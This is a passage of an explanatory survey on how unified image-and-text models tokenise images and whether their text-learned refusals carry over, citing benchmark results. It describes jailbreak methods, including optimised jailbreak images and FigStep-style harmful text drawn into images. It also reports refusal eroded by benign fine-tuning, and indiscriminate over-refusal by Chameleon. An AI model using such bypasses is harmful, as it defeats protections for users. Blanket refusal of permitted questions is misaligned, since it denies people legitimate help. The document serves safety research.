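# Safety risks when images and text share one discrete token stream

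## How images and text become one token stream

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every entry in the list, software picks one entry as the next token, and the process repeats. Several developers have extended this scheme to images by using a separate neural network, the image tokenizer, to convert an image into a sequence of discrete codes. The codes have numbers in the same vocabulary as the words, and one network predicts both. A sequence that mixes text tokens and image codes is a shared discrete stream.

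The design matters for safety because developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training uses only text. What a model learns about harm from text might also apply to images, because the same weights process both as tokens from one vocabulary. Whether it does needs to be tested, and the answer may depend on how images enter and leave the token stream.

### From pixels to codes

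Meta's Chameleon, a family of models from 2024, is the usual test case. When Rando, Korevaar and colleagues chose it for their attacks in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024), they knew of no other open-source model of its type. Its tokenizer turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens, each drawn from 8,192 possible codes, according to *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), a Meta paper that builds on the same architecture. The tokens form a 32-by-32 grid, so each stands for a block of roughly 16 by 16 pixels.

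The conversion takes two steps. First, an encoder maps the image to a list of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one for each position in the grid. For Chameleon, $T$ is 1,024, and each vector has 256 components, a figure that *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) also gives. The components of these pre-quantisation vectors can take any value.

Quantisation follows. The tokenizer holds a codebook, a fixed list of $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ of the same length as the $h_i$, and at each position it keeps only the index of the nearest entry. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, write the rule as

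$$q_i = \arg\min_{k} \lVert h_i - e_k \rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and "arg min" means the value of $k$ that makes the distance smallest. The list $q_1, \dots, q_T$ is the tokenised image. To reverse the process, a decoder looks up the codebook vector for each index and computes pixels from the grid of vectors. Developers train the encoder, codebook and decoder together so that the decoded picture resembles the original.

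Converting an image to tokens loses a good deal of information. Each token is one of 8,192 codebook entries, which takes 13 bits to specify. A Chameleon image has 1,024 tokens, so the language model receives 13,312 bits, or about 1.7 kilobytes, in place of the 786 kilobytes of raw pixels.

### A worked example

Suppose the vectors have two components instead of 256, and the codebook has four entries: $e_1 = (0, 0)$, $e_2 = (3, 0)$, $e_3 = (0, 3)$ and $e_4 = (3, 4)$. A small image has four positions, and the encoder produces the vectors on the left side of the table.

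| Position | $h_i$ | Distance to $e_1$ | to $e_2$ | to $e_3$ | to $e_4$ | Code $q_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.64 | 2.53 | 2.65 | 4.38 | 1 |
| 2 | (2.6, 0.9) | 2.75 | 0.98 | 3.34 | 3.13 | 2 |
| 3 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.41 | 1.61 | 3.13 | 4.12 | 1 |
| 4 | (2.5, 3.1) | 3.98 | 3.14 | 2.50 | 1.03 | 4 |

The first distance is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.64$. The image becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, 4. If the text vocabulary has ten entries, numbered 1 to 10, the image codes can take the numbers 11 to 14, and the language model receives 11, 12, 11, 14.

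Positions 1 and 3 get the same code although their vectors differ, and nothing later in the pipeline can distinguish them. Position 3 is also close to a border between codes. If its vector had been (1.6, 0.2), the distances to $e_1$ and $e_2$ would have swapped and the code would have been 2. The rule's output is constant between borders, so gradients, the slopes that guide both training and many attacks, do not pass through it.

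### One vocabulary, one sequence

Chameleon's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, of which 8,192, or one in eight, are image codes. The language model receives the index of each image code, not its codebook vector. During training, the model learns a separate vector, called an embedding, for every index, whether it stands for a word or an image code. In the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, each embedding has 4,096 components.

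A shared vocabulary does not by itself place an image code near the words for what it depicts. The model has to learn that relationship in training, and developers choose different starting points. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss open model from October 2026, built by adding 131,072 image codes with random embeddings to a finished text model. *Vision as a Dialect* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Tar, a model from researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and ByteDance. They took 65,536 word embeddings $E$ from an existing language model, froze them, and learned a single matrix $W$ that projects them into a codebook for images, $C = EW$. Every image code in Tar is therefore a transformed word embedding from the outset. If safety learned from text does carry over through the vocabulary, Tar looks like a more favourable case than Apertus,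 though that is a guess based on the design.

A tokenizer trained only to reproduce pixels may give similar codes to similar textures, whatever they depict, while one trained with a semantic signal may group images by content. The documents do not always make clear which kind of training a tokenizer had. Apertus uses the tokenizer of Emu3.5, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Xu and colleagues describe that tokenizer as trained solely to reconstruct pixels, but its developers report in *Emu3.5* (Emu3.5 Team, 2025) that they also trained it to match features from SigLIP, a network that links images with captions. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found that the choice of image tokenizer can also change how well the joint model handles text.

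Developers combine the two kinds of token by putting marker tokens around each image. *Emu3* (2024), the report on Emu3.5's predecessor, describes a typical training format. A document starts with a caption, followed by a marker for visual material, the resolution in plain text, a start-of-image token, and then the image codes. Other markers show where each row of the grid ends and where the image ends. Putting the caption first trains the model to generate an image from a description. For part of the data, the developers put the caption after the image, which trains the model to describe the image.

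Training uses a single objective throughout. For a mixed sequence $u_1, \dots, u_N$ the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log p(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

which penalises it for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. In Tar all the weights $w_i$ equal 1. Emu3's developers set them to 0.5 for image tokens, because images would otherwise dominate: a 512 by 512 picture takes 4,096 tokens in Emu3, and a caption far fewer.

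The model generates output by repeating the prediction step. Once the start-of-image token is in the sequence, the model continues with image codes instead of words. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes how Chameleon produces 1,024 of these codes, which a detokenizer then converts into an ordinary picture file, so no picture exists until the detokenizer runs.

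The last step contributes more in some models than in others. Chameleon's decoder mostly reconstructs what the codes already contain. Tar's codes carry meaning but little visual detail, so Han and colleagues use a second generative model to make the image from them. Emu3.5 has a plain decoder and an optional diffusion model, which produces an image from the same codes at twice the resolution by removing noise step by step. After a short additional training stage, Emu3.5 can also predict an image's codes in parallel, which is about 20 times faster than predicting them one at a time. It still generates text one token at a time.

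### Which models work this way

Much of the safety evidence comes from models that only partly resemble Chameleon, and the field's terminology makes this easy to miss. Early fusion means training one network on images and text together from the start. A unified multimodal model is any model that both interprets and generates images, by any method. Most older systems are adapter-based and fit neither definition. Their developers take a pretrained language model and a separate image encoder, then train a connecting layer that feeds the encoder's continuous vectors into the language model. LLaVA, the best-known example, connects the CLIP encoder to its language model through a linear layer and answers only in text.

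Several hybrids fall between Chameleon and LLaVA. One is Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which takes in images as continuous SigLIP features but generates them as codes from a codebook of 16,384, with a separate output layer for those codes (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Janus-Pro*). The same network therefore represents the images it receives differently from the images it produces.

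Two other unified models don't use discrete image tokens. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu et al., 2025) presents BAGEL, which generates images by rectified flow, a relative of diffusion. It uses one set of transformer weights for text and image understanding and another for image generation, and attention connects the two. *Harmonizing Visual Representations for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) presents Harmon, which uses one encoder for both image understanding and generation and is trained with a diffusion loss to fill in masked patches of an image.

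| Model | How images enter | How images leave | Origin of the language network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Discrete codes | Discrete codes | From scratch, text and images together |
| Emu3 | Discrete codes | Discrete codes | From scratch, text and images together |
| Tar | Discrete codes | Discrete codes, then a second generative model | Finished chat model (Qwen2.5-Instruct) |
| Apertus 1.5 | Discrete codes | Text output only | Pretrained text model (Apertus 1.0) |
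| Janus-Pro | Continuous features | Discrete codes, separate output layer | Pretrained text model (DeepSeek-LLM) |
| BAGEL | Continuous features | Rectified flow | Pretrained text model (Qwen2.5) |
| Harmon | Continuous features | Masked patches, diffusion loss | Finished chat model (Qwen2.5-Instruct) |
| LLaVA | Continuous features through an adapter | Text output only | Finished chat model (Vicuna) |

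The last column matters because failures could have quite different causes depending on what a model started from. Chameleon and Emu3 did not start from chat models, so any safety training they have came after they were trained on images. Tar, Harmon and LLaVA started from a chat model that had already been post-trained, and multimodal training then changed its weights. After Emu3's joint pretraining, its developers fine-tuned it separately for generating images and for answering questions about them, so Chen and colleagues list Emu3-Gen and Emu3-Chat as two models.

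Models have continued to use shared discrete streams since Chameleon. Emu3.5 (October 2025) has 34.1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 282,926 entries, with 151,854 for text and 131,072 for image codes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) classifies Emu3.5 and Emu3 as discrete-token models. *NextFlow* (2026) describes a model, trained on 6 trillion tokens, that predicts an image from coarse scale to fine instead of row by row.

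*LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a model for text, images and audio from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The model represents each image position with several codes. Its tokenizer picks the nearest codebook entry, subtracts it, and quantises the remainder. In the worked example, position 2 would leave a remainder of (2.6, 0.9) − (3, 0) = (−0.4, 0.9) for a second codebook. The first code alone therefore gives only a rough idea of the content.

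Apertus 1.5 takes the same kind of codes as input but cannot output them. The model learned to predict image codes in the first stage of its continued pretraining, but the developers restricted the prediction targets to text from the second stage on, and the released output layer covers only the text vocabulary. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether refusal responds to harmful image input, but not to study harmful image output. Xu and colleagues point to Gemma 4 12B and SenseNova-U1 as recent models that process images as continuous input rather than discrete codes, without a separate pretrained encoder.

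Outsiders know little about the large proprietary models. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the techniques behind GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 "remain undisclosed". Two papers from Meta, published within three months of each other in 2024, describe Gemini differently. Rando and colleagues cite it as an early-fusion model with a shared token space, while Lin and colleagues cite it as a model that joins separate encoders or decoders for each modality. The two descriptions cannot both be right about the same version. A safety result for GPT or Gemini is therefore not firm evidence about shared discrete streams.

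### Safety training, refusal and attack success

Safety training is the part of post-training in which developers teach a model to decline harmful requests. Usually they first fine-tune it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. They often then add preference training, in which people or a judge model compare answers to the same request and the model is trained to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Safety training is text-only when none of the examples contains an image. Preference training on images also exists, but it need not concern harm. Emu3's developers generated eight to ten images for each prompt, had three people score them for visual appeal and faithfulness to the prompt, and trained on the best and the worst. Rewarding faithfulness to a harmful prompt would favour compliance.

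A refusal is an explicit text statement that the model will not do what the user asked. To refuse to draw something, a model with a shared stream has to write words where it could have written the start-of-image token. Refusals can also come from outside the model. For commercial systems, *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for unified models, separates system-level refusals from the model's own. A harmless response is not necessarily a refusal, because the model may have misunderstood the request or lacked the skill to carry it out. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies responses as unsafe, explicitly refused, or harmless without a refusal.

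The standard measure in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the output counts as harmful:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of responses judged harmful}}{\text{number of harmful requests}}$$

The judge is nearly always another AI model. Rando and colleagues used 80 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, with one judge model to identify unsafe responses and another to identify refusals. Without any attack, Chameleon-7B gave unsafe responses to 2.5% of the requests (2) and refused 77.5% (62), which leaves about 16 responses that were neither. The attack success rate alone would therefore make the model look safer than its refusal rate does.

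Judging methods also differ. Peng and colleagues have their judge assess each output twice, once alone and once with a summary of what the user wanted, and count a response as safe only if it passes both times. The summary matters because an instruction to disconnect a red wire seems harmless unless the judge knows that the equipment carries high voltage. Their judge agreed with human raters in about 94% of cases. Lee and colleagues average the verdicts of three judge models, whose severity scores correlated with human ones at 0.96. All three judges belong to model families that the benchmark also tests, which is a slight concern, though the comparison with human scores partly addresses it. Rando and colleagues found that their judge sometimes counted gibberish as a successful attack, and they excluded responses full of special characters when they tested one of the defences.

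The word "attack" has different meanings in these figures. In Rando and colleagues' experiments, it can mean an image optimised over hundreds of steps with white-box access, which is access to the model's weights and gradients. Lee and colleagues report attack success rates for harmful requests that anyone could type or upload, with no optimisation. Their main results also don't include Chameleon, Emu3 or Tar. The same success rate in both studies would therefore describe different dangers in different kinds of model.

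## Does refusal survive joint training on images and text?

The argument that text-only safety training protects a shared discrete stream has three premises:

1. Refusal that a model learned from text survives joint training on images and text.
2. The model represents a harmful image much as it represents the same content in words, and refusal responds to that representation.
3. Refusal also governs image output.

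If refusal survives joint training and extends to both image inputs and image outputs, teaching a model to refuse in text covers the whole stream. A model that loses refusal during joint training is unsafe even for plain text requests. If it keeps refusal but doesn't connect it to images, it will answer questions about harmful pictures. If it applies refusal only to text output, it will generate images of things it would decline to describe in words.

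Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested a version of this argument on vision-language models, which take images and text but answer in text. They reasoned that such models fuse all their inputs in the language space, so safety training in text might be enough. They used unlearning, which is further training that suppresses harmful answers. Unlearning with text data alone brought the attack success rate below 8%, both for text attacks and for attacks that used images. Adding images to the unlearning data gave no benefit and could take six times as much computation. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) had less encouraging results. It found that unlearning transfers incompletely between images and text, and that it transfers better from text to images than from images to text.

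In both papers, the models learned to handle images before the unlearning. Developers who build a unified model on a finished chat model instead start with a model that already refuses, and that refusal has to survive all the later training.

### Uni-SafeBench

Peng and colleagues built Uni-SafeBench to test whether refusal survives joint training on images and text. The benchmark has 2,939 malicious queries in seven tasks. Of these, 630 are text requests for harmful text, 390 are requests for a harmful image, and 229 are requests to edit a harmless image into a harmful one. The remaining 1,690 are questions about an image, which the model answers in text. They include harmful images with harmless questions (467), harmless images with harmful questions (454), pairs in which both are harmful (455), and pairs that are harmful only in combination (314). One example of the last type pairs an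 image of a group of students with a question about which of them would make the best maths tutor, which invites the model to judge ability by appearance.

Most of the queries come from existing safety datasets and are sorted into 16 categories of harm, from financial privacy to self-harm. No suitable set of editing requests existed, so the researchers had language models draft requests and people rewrite them to sound like they came from real users.

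The study tested 16 models: two language models, three vision-language models, and eleven unified models. Nine of the unified models were open and two (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) were proprietary. Only Chameleon, Emu3 and two sizes of Tar use a shared discrete stream.

The main measure, Both-Safe, is the share of responses that pass both of the judge's checks. If $c_i$ is the verdict with the user's intent in view and $d_i$ the verdict on the output alone, then

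$$\text{Both-Safe} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,c_i \in \{\text{safe}, \text{refusal}\} \ \text{and}\ d_i = \text{safe}\,\big]$$

where the bold 1 counts a response if the condition in brackets holds. Harmless answers count as much as refusals, so a model can score well by misunderstanding the request. To catch models that are safe only because they are useless, Peng and colleagues also report scores on ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU for text and MMBench for questions about images.

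The 630 text requests give the cleanest test of whether refusal survived, because they involve no image in either direction. Five of the unified models have a safety-trained Qwen chat model listed as their starting point:

| Unified model | How it handles images | Starting model | Both-Safe of starting model | Both-Safe after unification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tar-7B | Shared discrete stream | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.981 | 0.660 |
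| BAGEL | Continuous input, rectified-flow output | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.981 | 0.514 |
| Show-o2 | Diffusion for images, next-token prediction for text | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.981 | 0.894 |
| Tar-1.5B | Shared discrete stream | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.965 | 0.876 |
| Harmon | One encoder, masked patches with diffusion loss | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.965 | 0.797 |

Each of the five scored lower than the language model it came from, but the drop after adding image generation varied widely. Show-o2 lost about 0.09 and BAGEL lost 0.47. Size did not help, since Tar-7B lost 0.32 and Tar-1.5B only 0.09.

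Tar is the most important case for shared streams. It builds its image codes from word embeddings, but this did not protect the larger model's refusals, even for text-only requests.

### The first token of the answer

A model that refuses usually does so from its first word, so the probabilities for that word are an early sign of whether it will refuse. Peng and colleagues measured these probabilities for Qwen2.5-7B, Tar-7B and BAGEL on the 630 text requests.

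Entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{t} p_t \ln p_t$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the distribution flattens. Refusal mass is the total probability of tokens that typically begin a refusal. The refusal margin compares the strongest refusal token with its strongest competitor. Peng and colleagues do not give their formula for it, but Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define a similar quantity as

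$$m = \max_{t \in \mathcal{R}} z_t - \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a list of refusal tokens, $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of compliance tokens, and $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. A logit is a raw score that the model converts into a probability by taking $e^{z_t}$ and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. A positive margin means that refusal scores higher than compliance.

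Suppose a model has only four possible first words, two of which begin a refusal, and that fine-tuning changes the logits as follows:

| First word | Type | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | Refusal | 5 | 0.930 | 3 | 0.206 |
| Unfortunately | Refusal | 2 | 0.046 | 1 | 0.028 |
| Sure | Compliance | 1 | 0.017 | 4 | 0.560 |
| Here | Compliance | 0 | 0.006 | 3 | 0.206 |

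Fine-tuning lowers the refusal mass from about 0.98 (0.930 + 0.046) to 0.23 and the margin from 4 (5 − 1) to −1 (3 − 4), and it raises the entropy from 0.31 to 1.08. "Sorry" still has a fifth of the probability, but software that always picks the most likely token would now choose "Sure". A model can therefore stop refusing while much of its tendency to refuse remains.

The real models changed far more:

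| Model | Entropy | Probability of likeliest token | Refusal mass | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.097 | 0.971 | 0.942 | +7.5 |
| Tar-7B | 0.537 | 0.857 | 0.173 | −6.4 |
| BAGEL | 2.880 | 0.287 | 0.00002 | −11.9 |

If the margins are logit differences, as Guo and colleagues define them, a margin of +7.5 means the best refusal token is about 1,900 times as likely as its best competitor, and a margin of −6.4 means the competitor is about 600 times as likely.

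Peng and colleagues suggest that unification flattens the distribution of token probabilities because refusal needs precision while generation needs variety. This explanation fits BAGEL better than Tar. Tar's most likely token still has an average probability of 0.857, so the distribution remains fairly concentrated at the start of a response, but the model has mostly switched to beginning with something other than a refusal.

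The first-token figures are also hard to reconcile with the judged responses. Qwen2.5-7B puts 94% of its first-token probability on refusal tokens, yet the judge found an explicit refusal in only 27.3% of its answers and classed nearly all the others as harmless. For Tar-7B, the published rates for the other tasks imply explicit refusals in roughly 31% of answers, slightly more than for Qwen. The judge may have labeled some of Qwen's refusals as harmless answers, or the list of refusal tokens may be too broad. Neither problem affects Both-Safe much, because it treats refusals and harmless answers alike, but the refusal rates are a weaker basis for comparing models.

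Peng and colleagues found that Tar occasionally produced image tokens on some text-only tasks, which only a model with image codes in its vocabulary can do. They treat this as a hint that decoding both kinds of token together causes interference, but not as the main explanation for the loss of safety.

### Unification or ordinary fine-tuning?

Peng and colleagues call the pattern "unification-induced safety degradation", but they add that the term covers the whole process, including new data, objectives and architecture, rather than one cause. Some of their comparisons cannot show degradation even in this broad sense. They compare Janus-Pro's score of 0.635 on malicious text with the 0.978 of DeepSeek-VL-Chat, an adapter-based model from the same company. But Janus-Pro started from a base model with no safety training, so it had no trained refusals to lose. DeepSeek-VL-Base is a fairer comparison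 because it also lacks safety training, and it scored 0.648, almost the same as Janus-Pro. JanusFlow, a smaller relative, also started from a base model, and Emu3's developers trained it from scratch, although the benchmark lists a Llama backbone for it. The two models' low scores, 0.162 and 0.173, show that they are unsafe, but not that unification made them less safe.

The two DeepSeek-VL models share a design and a language backbone, but the version with safety alignment scored 0.33 higher, almost exactly what Tar-7B lost relative to Qwen. Qwen2.5-VL, an adapter-based model that did receive safety alignment, scored 0.987. A model trained on images can evidently still refuse harmful text, at least when it answers only in text. According to Peng and colleagues, current unified models generally get no safety training after unification.

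Researchers have known for some years that models can easily lose refusal during fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instruction data made them less safe. It also pointed out that developers of vision-language models fine-tune already trained language models in much the same way.

The best control for Tar comes from Guo and colleagues, who studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself among other models. They fine-tuned all its weights on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of harmless text instructions and answers. Training took only 25 updates, with five passes in batches of 20. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, rose from 7.27% to 63.6%. When they fine-tuned on Dolly, a dataset similar to Alpaca, it rose to 73.6%. Accuracy on MMLU changed much less, falling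 from 74.3% to 69.7%.

After extra safety training on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, Qwen's attack success rate was zero, but training it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 67.5%. In a Llama model, choosing the harmless examples whose training signal least resembled that of harmful data lowered the rate, but only to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random selection.

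None of this involved images. The benchmarks and judges differ from Peng and colleagues', so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but a handful of ordinary text examples can evidently do damage on the scale seen in Tar. Tar's training was much heavier, with Han and colleagues updating the whole language model in both training stages on a mixture that included 23 million image-text pairs made for image generation. The damage seems to depend on how much of the network is updated. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, 100 examples left Qwen's attack success rate at 4.5%.

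In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned LLaMA-2 Chat 7B into an adapter-based vision-language model. They used LLaVA's training data, after removing every text or image that a classifier flagged as unsafe. The average attack success rate on text-only tests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while the model's other language abilities hardly changed.

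Given these experiments, the simplest explanation for the loss of refusal is fine-tuning without refusals, since the loss requires neither harmful data nor images. Unification may still have an effect of its own, and Show-o2's small loss suggests that the training recipe matters. Peng and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on only the text part of Tar's data with the same model fine-tuned on the full mixture for the same number of updates.

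The distinction matters in practice because a loss of this kind seems to take little data to repair. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to zero after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. They argue that the model still recognises harmful requests but that this recognition no longer leads to a refusal. As part of their evidence, they examined intermediate layers and found that the refusal signal still grows with depth after fine-tuning but the compliance signal overtakes it, much as in the example above. They also copied the final layer's activations from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token. The recovery with so few examples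 is better evidence that the knowledge was still there.

The repair might not be as easy in a unified model. Lee, Kim and colleagues tried two ways of adding safety examples, all from a dataset of images paired with text. One of them, mixing the examples into the image training, cut attack success from 96.2% to 3.1% on image tests but only from 54.4% to 44.8% on text tests. Refusal learned with images carried over poorly to plain text, which matches the asymmetry that *One Modality to Forget Them All* found for unlearning.

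Training on the safety examples afterwards worked much better, with rates of 0.7% on both kinds of test. The model then refused 73.2% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Lee, Kim and colleagues present this as a drawback of safety tuning, though the original LLaMA-2 Chat had already refused 68%. A clearer drawback was weaker image understanding, with average accuracy falling from 64.3% to 42.3%. Nearly all of that drop came from one benchmark, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. The trade-off is not inevitable, because averaging the weights of a safety-tuned model and a more capable one gave low attack success with little loss of accuracy.

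### Chameleon, which refuses almost every question about an image

Chameleon learned to refuse only after joint training. Meta (2024) released two sizes of the model for research in June, described them as "safety tuned", and withheld the ability to generate images. The announcement does not say whether the safety examples included images. Chameleon therefore shows what safety training can do in a shared-stream model, but not whether text examples alone would have the same effect.

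It has the highest Both-Safe score in Uni-SafeBench, 99.3% over the five tasks that produce text. Its usefulness score on questions about images is 0.245, the lowest of any model tested, compared with 0.643 for Emu3 and 0.838 for BAGEL. Peng and colleagues attribute the low usefulness score to indiscriminate refusal, but this is an inference because they did not measure how often models refuse harmless requests. Poor image understanding could also contribute.

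The pattern of refusals supports their reading, however. Chameleon refused 99.1% of harmful questions about harmless images, as a careful model should. But it also refused 94.4% of harmless questions about harmful images, and 93.0% of the pairs in which image and question are harmful only in combination. Spotting the harm in those pairs takes some reasoning, and Gemini refused just 13.1% of them. A research model from 2024 is unlikely to have been so much better at it, so Chameleon probably refuses questions about images in general.

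The judge found that Chameleon explicitly refused 45.6% of malicious text-only requests, about half its rate for the image questions, but almost none of its answers were harmful. Rando and colleagues found a higher refusal rate, 77.5%, using different requests and a different judge. Chameleon's MMLU score of 0.508 is slightly above Janus-Pro's, so it can evidently do ordinary text tasks.

If that reading is right, images do affect whether Chameleon refuses, but their presence matters more than their content. The model's high safety score is then poor evidence that it has a shared representation of harm for images and text, because a filter that rejected every request with an image would have scored about as well.

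### Harmful images, harmful text and image output

Uni-SafeBench also allows a rough comparison between harmful images and harmful text. JanusFlow, which generates images by rectified flow rather than from discrete codes, had a Both-Safe score of 0.193 when only the image was harmful and 0.505 when the question was harmful too. Peng and colleagues conclude that explicitly harmful words trigger leftover safety behaviour more effectively than harmful pictures do.

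The comparison is imperfect because the three sets of queries come from different datasets and cover different mixtures of harm. When the question was harmful and the image harmless, JanusFlow scored 0.328, so harmful words alone account for less than half of the difference. JanusFlow also refused only 7.3% of requests in which the question and image were both harmful, so most of its safe answers were not refusals.

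Results for the shared discrete streams are closer together. Emu3 scored 0.221 when only the image was harmful and 0.249 when only the question was, and Tar-7B scored 0.679 and 0.756. Harmon scored higher for harmful images (0.602) than for harmful questions (0.460). The evidence for a textual bias is more consistent in vision-language models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that refusal in ten of them depends mainly on the text. When Lee, Kim and colleagues gave an adapter-based model preference training on text-only safety data, attack success fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text tests but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on image tests.

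The benchmark reports no refusals from any open unified model asked to generate a harmful image. Peng and colleagues attribute this to pipelines that separate image generation from the part of the model that could refuse. The method also partly explains the result, because the instructions for judging image outputs offer only "safe" and "unsafe" as labels, with none for refusals. In UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues also found unified models more vulnerable when the output was an image than when it was text.

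Many of the pictures were still harmless. On this task, Emu3 had a Both-Safe score of 0.708 and JanusFlow had 0.762. JanusFlow also had the lowest score for following ordinary image prompts, so some of its apparent safety may come from failing to draw what the user asked for.

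## Does harmful content in an image trigger refusal learned from text?

The second premise is that a model represents a harmful image much as it represents the same content in words, and that refusal responds to that representation. Either claim could be false on its own. The resulting failures look alike in the model's behavior, because in both cases it does what the user asked.

### Recognition failure and refusal failure

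Suppose a user uploads a picture of a pipe bomb and asks how to make the object in it. A model might fail to recognise the harm, mistaking the bomb for plumbing and explaining how to cut a pipe. It might also identify the bomb correctly but list its parts instead of refusing. More refusal training might fix the second failure, but the first requires the model to learn to recognise the bomb before it can refuse.

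Researchers can tell these failures apart by asking the model about the image separately from the request. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) reports such a test on 60 pairs of one safe and one unsafe image. Three adapter-based models answered a perception question about each image and gave a verdict on whether the case was safe. Qwen2.5-VL judged 24 of the unsafe images safe, though it had perceived 19 of them correctly. InternVL3 judged 39 safe and had perceived 30 of them correctly, and Gemma-3 judged 15 safe and had perceived 12 correctly. In about four in five misses, then, the model identified the content but did not judge it harmful. Gemma-3 missed the fewest partly because it was more cautious. It also judged 22 safe images unsafe, compared with 8 for each of the others.

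Detecting harm in a model's activations with a probe does not show that the model uses that information to refuse. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, studied adapter-based models given images and questions that are harmless alone but harmful together. Standard methods found internal signals that picked out the harmful combinations, some almost perfectly. Removing these signals either left most refusals in place or damaged the model's ability to write coherent text.

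### Harmful words and harmful pictures

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* makes the broadest comparison of words and pictures, covering ten vision-language models. It uses 472 harmful requests and combines eight image conditions with three kinds of text. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, a safe photo, a picture of the harmful subject, and the request itself drawn as text in three styles. The text was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction that said the image shows an activity and asked for the steps to perform it. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal.

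The table gives refusal rates in per cent, averaged over the ten models. The last column is for the plain style of drawn text.

| Text | No image | Safe photo | Harmful picture | Harmful request drawn as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 92.6 | 95.0 | 90.9 | 89.4 |
| Unrelated harmless question | 2.6 | 13.9 | 18.0 | 29.2 |
| Neutral instruction | – | – | 65.3 | 87.5 |

When the text was harmful, the image hardly changed the average refusal rate. When the question was harmless but the picture was harmful, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. The study treats this as evidence that refusal depends on the text, but answering a harmless question is appropriate even beside a disturbing picture. The comparison with safe photos is more informative. Harmful pictures raised the average refusal rate by only about four points over safe ones, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the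 two rates were 18.6% and 18.4%. Most of these refusals were evidently a response to the presence of a photo, whatever it showed.

The neutral instruction is a better test of the premise, because only the image can make it harmful. The models refused 65.3% of these requests, with rates from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. So harmful pictures can trigger refusal without any harmful words, though drawn text does so more reliably. Some of that gap could exist because the models recognize harmful intent less easily in a picture of a scene than in a sentence. The paper does not report how often the models refuse the neutral instruction with a safe photo, so some of the refusals may have nothing to do with harm.

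Models can be more likely to comply with harmful instructions when the text appears in an image. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three reasoning models, with simple safety guidance in the prompt, on 100 samples from FigStep, an attack that puts harmful instructions in an image as readable text. The attack success rate for LLaVA-CoT was zero when the instructions were given as ordinary text and 51.5% when they were given as images. The rate rose from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision and from 2% to 21% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

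### What a blank image does

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text. They added a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and to 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

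Using both sets of requests lets them distinguish a model that refuses more of everything from one that has become better at spotting harm. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, then

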